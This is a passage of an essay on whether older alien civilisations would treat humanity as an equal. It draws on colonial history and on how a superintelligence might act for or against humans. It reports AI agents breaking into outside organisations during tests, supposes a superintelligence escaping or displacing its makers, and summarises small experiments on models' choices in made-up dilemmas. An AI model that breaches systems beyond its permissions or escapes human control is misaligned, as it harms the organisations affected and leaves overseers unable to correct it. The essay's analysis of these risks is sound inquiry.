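Japan and Ethiopia both became strong enough to defeat a European empire, and each then gained some standing but not full equality.

In 1858 Japan signed treaties with the United States and four European powers, a few years after American warships had forced it to open its ports. Under the treaties, foreigners accused of crimes in Japan went before their own consuls instead of Japanese judges, and Japan could not set its own tariffs. Japanese governments spent decades trying to change these terms. They introduced a Western-style criminal code in 1882 and a constitution in 1889, while building a modern army and navy.

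Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan in a treaty signed on 16 July 1894, nine days before Japan's war with China began. Japan had not yet won a major foreign war, so victory can't explain this concession. Japan's new laws probably helped, because they answered Britain's main objection to Japanese courts. But Britain could also see Japan's growing navy, and it wanted a counterweight to Russia. The courts closed in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911.

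Japan defeated Russia in 1905. Under the Treaty of Portsmouth that September, Russia accepted Japan's dominance in Korea and handed over the southern half of Sakhalin and its lease on Port Arthur. The art critic Okakura Kakuzo wrote in *The Book of Tea* (1906) that the typical Westerner had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, but "calls her civilised since she began to commit wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields".

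Okakura's remark fits Hobbes well, but the respect Japan won had limits. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan sat with the leading powers and asked them to put a statement of racial equality into the founding document of the League of Nations. Eleven of the 17 delegates present voted for it, but it failed because President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that the vote had to be unanimous. Japan had also done little to extend equality to others, and had annexed Korea in 1910.

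Ethiopia's dispute with Italy began with a difference between the Amharic and Italian texts of the Treaty of Wuchale (1889). The Amharic text allowed the emperor to use Italy's help in dealing with other powers, but the Italian text required him to, and Italy told the rest of Europe that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Emperor Menelik II rejected the treaty in 1893, and Italy invaded two years later. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, an Ethiopian army of about 100,000 defeated an Italian force of around 17,000. That October, Italy signed the Treaty of Addis Ababa, which cancelled the earlier treaty and recognised Ethiopia as fully independent. Within about a year, Britain and France had both sent missions to negotiate with Menelik.

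This success didn't last. A 1908 treaty with France gave French citizens in Ethiopia the kind of consular protection that Japan had just escaped. Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923, which formally made it Italy's equal. But Italy invaded again in 1935, with aircraft and poison gas. The League imposed sanctions that left out oil, then dropped them in July 1936, after Italy had conquered the country. Ethiopia had more legal standing in 1935 than in 1896 but less power relative to Italy, and its legal standing did not prevent the conquest.

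### The Cherokee

The Cherokee did nearly everything that white Americans said a civilised nation should do, but had little power to resist. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. At the time, Cherokee fighters could still raid frontier settlements, and the American army was tiny. In 1827 the Cherokee adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. A year later they started a newspaper, printed partly in a script that Sequoyah, a Cherokee man, had invented.

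Georgia claimed authority over Cherokee land anyway. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, although Cherokee soldiers had fought on his side in 1814. In December 1835, a small group without authority from the Cherokee government signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for five million dollars and land in what is now Oklahoma. The army began rounding up the Cherokee in 1838. About 16,000 had to move, and perhaps 4,000 died.

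The Seminole in Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842. Around 1,500 United States soldiers died in the war, and most of the Seminole still had to leave, but a few hundred stayed for good. Being able to do harm helped them, though not nearly enough to make them equals.

The law did matter in the long run. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the neighbouring Creek Nation in Oklahoma, and a state court applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee a year later. The rulings came much too late for the people who had to leave in 1838, and could help their descendants only because the Cherokee had survived as a nation and the United States still had courts that could hold the government to its treaties. A species destroyed by a first strike could not benefit from a later ruling in its favour.

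### Protection without power

The powerful sometimes accept large costs to protect people who can do them little harm. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for about 60 years. Enslaved people could fight back. Those in Haiti had overthrown their masters by 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica came shortly before Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire. But neither revolt threatened Britain itself, and self-interest doesn't easily explain such a long and expensive campaign.

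Animals are a cleaner test, because they can't organise a revolt. Britain banned cruelty to cattle in 1822 and legally recognised in 2022 that octopuses, crabs and lobsters can feel. Yet humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most animal protection laws limit how people treat animals but still let people own and kill them, which is close to what Hume meant by "gentle usage".

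A closer comparison for humanity may be the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who number perhaps a hundred and hunt with bows. India has 1.4 billion people and nuclear weapons, but it forbids anyone to come within about nine kilometres of the island. When islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, India left his body there and punished none of them. But India counts the island as its territory without having asked them, and their protection lasts only as long as India chooses to provide it.

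If the weak are treated well only because the strong permit it, that treatment can end. Hume wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans tempted them to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". If he was right, a large gap in power can weaken the kindness that he thought should protect the weak.

### How far colonial contact is a guide

In Live Science's *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn* (2023), three members of an Indigenous studies group that advised SETI researchers describe James Cook's 1768 voyage to the Pacific. The Royal Society sent him to observe Venus from Tahiti and forbade any colonial activity. But the British Crown ordered him to map and claim territory on the way home, and colonisation followed. So even if alien scientists promised to leave humans alone, another group from the same species might have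 different plans.

The article also describes how Columbus and later explorers judged Native Americans less advanced because they lacked writing, which helped justify forcing them into servitude. The Cherokee case suggests that writing wouldn't have protected them, since a stronger side that wants something can usually find another standard that the weaker side doesn't meet.

Contact between human societies is limited evidence about contact between species, because everyone involved shared one biology. This made disease more dangerous. Smallpox and other diseases killed a large share of Native Americans, while microbes from another planet would probably not be adapted to infect humans. But shared biology also let strangers read fear on each other's faces, learn each other's languages and have children together. Abolitionists could imagine themselves as slaves, which an alien might find much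 harder.

The gaps in power were also small compared with the one between humanity and Case A. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europeans, including Italians, and Japan's flagship in 1905 came from a British shipyard. Humans could not buy weapons from Case A's rivals and would have to develop their own, probably with a superintelligence.

The cases are also less independent than they seem, because the colonial powers copied one another, competed for the same territory and shared many beliefs about race. A dozen treaties broken by European empires and their former colonies are weaker evidence about intelligent life in general than a dozen broken by unrelated species would be.

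The evidence about incentives may apply to another species better than the evidence about feelings. The United States broke its 1791 guarantee to the Cherokee once it no longer had much to fear from doing so. This is the commitment problem, which doesn't depend on human biology. What the stronger side wanted also mattered. Georgians wanted Cherokee land for cotton, and prospectors had found gold there, while India wants very little from North Sentinel. An older species may not want anything that humans have, at least until humans begin settling the stars around it.

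## Would others be dealing with humanity or with its superintelligence?

Humans might not settle those stars themselves. The ships would probably carry machines, and a superintelligence would design them, steer them and decide what they did on arrival. An older species that wanted an agreement would first have to find out whether it was dealing with humans or with the superintelligence.

Governments on Earth have been wrong about who held power in another country. In 1858 American diplomats signed a treaty with officials of the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and treated him as the country's sovereign. The emperor had refused to approve the treaty. Within ten years the shogun had lost power to supporters of the emperor.

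### Three ways to share control

Humans might direct the superintelligence, as a government directs an army. The threat to others would then come from whoever gave the orders, perhaps one country or one company. Humanity could be an equal in the ordinary sense, as a party that makes agreements and has the means to keep them. But its promises would be no more reliable than the people who could override them. If humans promised in 2100 to leave Case A's star alone, their descendants in 2600 could order the machine to ignore the promise.

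The superintelligence might instead act for humans on its own judgement, like a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. The danger to others would then depend on what it thought humans needed. If it decided that humans would be safer without Case A, it could act without their agreement. Other species would probably accept the machine as their equal, and human claims would count because the machine pressed them. Humans might live very well but have little say in what it did.

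If the superintelligence had displaced humans, it would be the only threat to another species and the only possible equal. Humans might be extinct, or survive on a reserve, much as the people of North Sentinel Island do. An older species could see humans as victims of the superintelligence or as foolish for releasing it, but killing any survivors would not make the older species safer.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations. Nobody can therefore assume that humans would stay in control of far more capable AI.

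Distance would weaken humans' control of their machines, even if it were complete at home. A ship near Case A that asked Earth for instructions would wait a century for the answer. Case A would therefore meet a machine acting on its own judgement, under orders at least 50 years old, whoever was in charge in the Solar System.

Case A would also find it hard to tell from home who was in charge. Its telescopes would show collectors going up around the Sun, whoever had ordered them. Earth might offer the best clue. If the collectors let sunlight reach it and its air still held oxygen, something in the Solar System presumably valued the life there, but Earth would look much the same whether humans were in charge or a superintelligence was preserving them.

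### Are the older civilisations machines too?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in Nautilus in 2016 that the greatest intelligences in the universe may be "postbiological", descended from civilisations that were once biological. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the transistors in a chip switch billions of times. Machines can also back themselves up and survive long journeys in space. Judging by human progress, she thinks the change from biological to machine intelligence may take only a few hundred years. If it took 300 years and civilisations lasted a million, only about 1 in 3,000 would be going through it at any moment. Most of the others would be much older than ours, and would already have made the change if they were ever going to.

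Humans are the only known example of a species moving toward superintelligent machines, and they haven't completed the transition. Some species might ban such machines and enforce the ban for a very long time. Schneider's argument is more convincing for Case B than for Case A, because machines are much better suited than animals to crossing between galaxies, and a species that stays at home has less need of them.

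If Case A were a machine that had displaced its makers, it would have reason to doubt any promise from humans who were still building their own superintelligence. If its makers had kept control of it, they would know that control was possible, and might want to find out whether humans could control theirs too.

Schneider also doubts that such machines would be conscious. People need conscious attention mostly for new and difficult tasks, and a superintelligence might find nothing new or difficult. A machine with no experience might have no reason to value beings that feel, and might wonder whether biological beings can feel at all. Peter Singer holds that a being must be able to suffer to have interests that count morally. On his view, humans would have such interests and a machine without feelings would not, regardless of which had more power. An older species that agreed with Singer might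 bargain with the machine because of the danger it posed, but still think that only the humans were owed moral concern.

The possibility of hostile machines makes Schneider more cautious about sending messages into space. One hostile civilisation among millions could destroy us. She would have humans wait until they were confident that superintelligence was safe, and then ask their own machines how to recognise others.

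### The argument for hurrying

The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a similar prediction and draws a stronger conclusion. He assumes that Earth's history is typical, so if AI here is on course to become superintelligent and then travel to other stars, AI elsewhere has probably already done so. Some civilisations may have started hundreds of millions of years before us. Any advanced civilisation we meet is therefore likely to be artificial.

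He expects it to be hostile for two reasons, the Dark Forest argument and what he calls the Galactic Colonization Imperative. According to the second, a growing civilisation eventually runs short of resources on its own planet, and natural selection may favour those that expand. Even a peaceful species might take the stars around it for fear that somebody worse would take them first. An alien superintelligence could then have a reason to take Earth before humans spread beyond it.

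Naudé supports the first reason with two small games. In one, Earth chooses whether to broadcast. If it does, a civilisation at the nearest star can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike destroys humanity and gives the attacker a gain, $g$, the value of preventing a future human attack. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. Since any gain is better than zero, the aliens strike, and humans who foresee this don't broadcast.

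In the other game, the aliens already know about Earth and move first. If they wait, humans get a turn and can destroy them for a similar gain. Peace is again worth zero, so humans would use that turn to strike, and the aliens therefore strike first.

The zeros determine both results. In the broadcasting game, a friendly reply from another civilisation is worth exactly as much to humans as hearing nothing. Striking is also free, although Naudé writes that an attacker might give away its own position. If peace is worth $b$ and a strike has a cost of $c$, the aliens should strike only if

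$$g - c > b$$

With $b$ and $c$ at zero, this holds for any positive gain. If the gain is 10, the cost is 5 and peace is worth 6, the aliens should wait. If humans face the same numbers, they will wait too, so the aliens can safely let them have a turn.

The gain from striking is the value of preventing an attack, so it depends on how likely that attack is. The second game assumes the fear it is supposed to explain, because the aliens and humans would each strike on the grounds that the other would. If neither side would attack except out of fear, both gains disappear, and waiting is as good as striking even if peace is worth nothing.

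Naudé calls his analysis a thought experiment and admits that it may reflect human prejudices. He cites Gale and colleagues, who suggest that superintelligences might prefer to collaborate or to avoid one another, because evolution did not shape them to see rivals everywhere. A very advanced civilisation might also be able to make whatever it wanted at home and study the Galaxy from there.

Even so, he concludes that we should speed up AI, because we may need it to detect alien civilisations and protect ourselves from them. He also recommends faster economic growth and more research into why we see no aliens. In the newspaper Daily Maverick, *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024) similarly warned that halting AI might leave humanity defenceless against an extraterrestrial AI.

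The weakness of this advice is its timing. Naudé cites Robin Hanson's estimate that we should meet an expanding civilisation in around 500 million years. Suppose an attack is certain within that time and equally likely in every century. Having a defence ready a century sooner would then reduce the chance of being caught without one by 1 in 5 million. If losing control of our own superintelligence would be as bad as the attack, hurrying is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of losing control by less than 1 in 5 million. A rushed project seems unlikely to add so little risk.

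Hurrying to build a superintelligence makes more sense if a weapon is already on its way. If Case A launched a weapon on seeing early television, the weapon might arrive in 2086, and humans would badly want to have a superintelligence by then. But if Case A is still deciding whether to strike, a faster rise gives it more reason to do so. Naudé repeats the advice of Baum and colleagues not to look like a rapidly expanding civilisation, which is hard to reconcile with his plan to grow quickly and spread into the Galaxy.

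It also isn't clear that the plan would save humans. Naudé describes the goal as a faster transition to a "post-human, AGI led civilization". If the AGI displaced humans during that transition, it might defend the Solar System well without protecting them.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) recommends humility instead of haste. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whichever agents' preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be superintelligences, civilisations that hold whole galaxies, people running a simulation we live in, or gods.

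Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. If our world is a simulation, somebody is running it. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics also predict a vast number of other universes. None of these possibilities requires advanced aliens near us, so the host might exist even if Case A and Case B don't. Bostrom says such aliens are arguably unlikely in the part of the universe we can observe.

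According to Bostrom, a host that can never reach us could still influence us if each side can predict what the other will do. Suppose identical twins are in separate rooms, each with a button that costs her $1 and gives her sister $10. If the twins always think alike, each can expect her sister to press if she does, so both can gain $9 without communicating. Similarly, a distant civilisation might do something humans value if it predicted that humans or their machines would do the same for it.

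Bostrom says little about what the host's norms would be. He guesses that a good cosmic citizen would cooperate widely, respect the host's preferences and help to settle conflicts, and could still use some of its resources for its own purposes. He leaves open how much influence a newcomer would deserve. Each civilisation might get one vote, or one vote per unit of energy, or older or more powerful civilisations might get more votes. Humans shouldn't pick their favourite rule and insist on it.

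His reasons for obeying such norms are partly prudential, since our fate may depend on how we behave, and partly moral. If everyone else in a railway sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to force it shut still has a reason not to. And if there are moral truths, a host that knows more than we do about everything else may well know more about them too.

Bostrom therefore argues that we should build a superintelligence that will become a good cosmic citizen, much as parents try to raise a child who will be a good member of the community. The host may want us to build one because humans alone can neither work out its norms nor do much about them. It would therefore dislike delays that made it much more likely that we never built one. Bostrom compares a six-month pause by the leading developer, which is a year ahead of its rivals and stops to check its safety measures,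 with a six-month worldwide government ban on running advanced models. The developer's pause will probably end by itself because its rivals catch up, whereas the ban puts officials in place and creates a public mood that could make it permanent.

Whether the host would want humans to keep control is less certain. Human wants are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for sure than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A machine that had escaped human control might try to get as much as it could, so the host would have a reason to prefer a machine that shared human values. But Bostrom also considers a host made up mostly of machines that escaped their own makers. If such machines usually ended up with the same goal, the host might prefer that ours escape too.

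A superintelligence that was a good cosmic citizen would be an odd representative for humanity. In Bostrom's most extreme example, a superintelligence would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. If humans relied on this machine to bargain with Case B, it would give way whenever it judged that the host sided with Case B.

### Objections to the host

A critique from 2026 breaks Bostrom's argument into a ladder of five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

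1. Advanced civilisations and superintelligences are rational in some sense that we would recognise.
2. Some of them can coordinate over enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens far away.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or practical reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all five being true would be only about 17 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that five claims can each be likely and still be unlikely to all be true.

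The second claim may be the weakest. Civilisations that meet could develop norms through repeated dealings, as countries do, but light delays make such dealings rare. Those that never meet would have to reason as the twins do. That works for the twins because they are copies of each other. Two species that evolved separately might think so differently that neither could infer the other's choice from its own. A superintelligence also couldn't establish by thought alone that a host exists, and might have to find evidence, for example by searching the sky.

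The third claim may also fail, because advanced civilisations might not want to influence anyone. They might hide, turn inward, or sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. If the host is only a small fraction of all advanced civilisations, it's unclear why its preferences should bind the rest.

The critique also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect one another to keep it. If one party can easily impose a rule on everyone else, the others may be wise to obey, but they have much less moral reason to. Whether humans would be citizens of Bostrom's cosmopolis or merely its subjects therefore depends on the gap in power, as Hume would have expected.

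### What today's models choose

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) tests whether written instructions can make current AI models favour such a host. ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that one should cooperate with distant minds that reason similarly, as the twins do.

The experimenter began with 37 principles based on Anthropic's early published rules for its models. Six AI delegates then proposed changes to each principle. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, lists the delegates as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School and a representative of the host. A final step combined their proposals into a "constitution" that assumed either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance that the host exists. Models then read a constitution and answered 30 invented dilemmas, choosing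 between human welfare, less suffering and the host's presumed wishes. Most models answered all 30 three times.

With no constitution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put human welfare first in 53 per cent of answers, reducing suffering in 40 per cent and the host in 7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 18 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 per cent, but Opus 4.6's by only 3 points.

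Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the advice to choose as if setting a policy for all similar minds. It moved Gemini 3 Pro further, by 25 points. This suggests that Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to mentions of the cosmos. But dropping a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering could also explain part of the difference. In one dilemma, where trillions of simulated beings were in pain, that rule led several models that had favoured the host to change their answer.

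Two copies of an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, also debated Bostrom's paper with each other. The copy instructed to be more sympathetic to the host had largely conceded to its critic after about 22 turns.

These tests are small, and other AI models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth. A model's choice in a story is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, and weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do. The results show how much a model's choice can depend on who trained it and what it has read. An older species that had watched one human superintelligence could not safely assume that the next would treat it the same way.

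### Warning the neighbours

Under a 2025 online proposal, humans would warn other civilisations that Earth may soon create a hostile superintelligence. They would send the message while they still control their own transmitters, and would advise the receivers not to run code or build machines from instructions in any later signal without first checking who sent it. They would also ask the receivers to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well.

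The warning is meant partly to help its receivers. The proposal favours distant targets such as the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, because receivers there would have the most time to prepare. Even a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would reach Andromeda about 25,000 years after a warning sent at the same moment. A harmful signal would follow much more closely, because it would travel as fast as the warning.

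The proposal is also meant to influence our own superintelligence, which might hesitate to kill humans if somebody powerful could be listening. Sparing them could take very few resources, since leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up half a billionth of the Sun's output. If the punishment for killing humans were losing everything, a chance of punishment greater than about 1 in 2 billion would be enough to make sparing them the better choice.

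This reasoning works only on a machine that weighs risks to itself against what it wants. *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* suggests a similar form of deterrence but acknowledges that it would not work on an AI that makes no such trade-offs. There might also be an equally small chance that the listeners would punish the machine for sparing humans. Even without a message, the machine would know that aliens might exist.

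One commenter thought contact was very unlikely to succeed, because any aliens are far away in an unknown direction and a strong signal needs a huge amount of energy. Another asked why older civilisations wouldn't already know what was happening here. A third dismissed the idea as science fiction and thought the money would do more good saving lives in sub-Saharan Africa. A defender of the idea compared sending the message to shouting out of an open window that a man in the room is about to kill you, when neither you nor the man knows whether the police are outside.

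The proposal dismisses the fear that a broadcast would attract an attack. It argues that Earth's air has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, and that humans would almost certainly have a superintelligence to defend or represent them by the time anyone received the message and responded. The second argument is plausible for Case A, since no response could arrive for a century, but less certain for closer neighbours. If a superintelligence didn't exist until 2050, anyone within about 12 light years could answer a message sent in 2026 before then. A probe already in the Solar System could respond within hours.

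The warning is also new information to a species that has already detected life here, because signs of life don't show that a planet's inhabitants expect to build something dangerous within a few years. A nervous species might take the message as an admission that humans may soon be dangerous and attack sooner, while a kinder one might learn that humans and their machine could be on different sides and that it should try to spare the humans.

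### Where the proposals conflict

| | Pace of AI development | Signals | Whose side the superintelligence is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naudé | Faster | Silence for now | Earth's, or a post-human successor's |
| Bostrom | No delay that might become permanent | No advice | The host's and humanity's, within the host's norms |
| The warning proposal | Expects a superintelligence soon | A deliberate broadcast | Possibly only its own |

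The warning breaks the silence that both Naudé and Schneider recommend. Naudé and Bostrom both worry about long delays, but they want different machines. A machine built to defeat alien superintelligences might be a quarrelsome citizen, and a machine that would shut itself down to please the host would be useless against the enemy Naudé expects. The warning does have something in common with Bostrom's paper, because a rule that rewards machines for treating their makers well would be a cosmic norm if enough civilisations followed it.

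Much of the disagreement is about who will be in control. Speeding up AI to defend humans makes sense only if the AI will take their side. The choice of norms matters most if the AI will act on its own judgement, and broadcasting a warning is most useful if humans are about to lose control. Since nobody knows which will happen, the safest steps are those that help in all three cases, such as taking the time to make the AI reliable. Broadcasting a warning is harder to justify, because humans couldn't take it back if they turned out to have kept control.

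Reliability would mean different things to humans and to their neighbours, however. Humans would want to be able to correct the superintelligence's mistakes, while Case A would want it to keep its promises even if humans ordered it to break them. Engineers might satisfy both by letting humans change anything except a short list of commitments to outsiders, such as staying away from certain stars. But Case A could not inspect the superintelligence from 50 light years away to confirm that the list was there.
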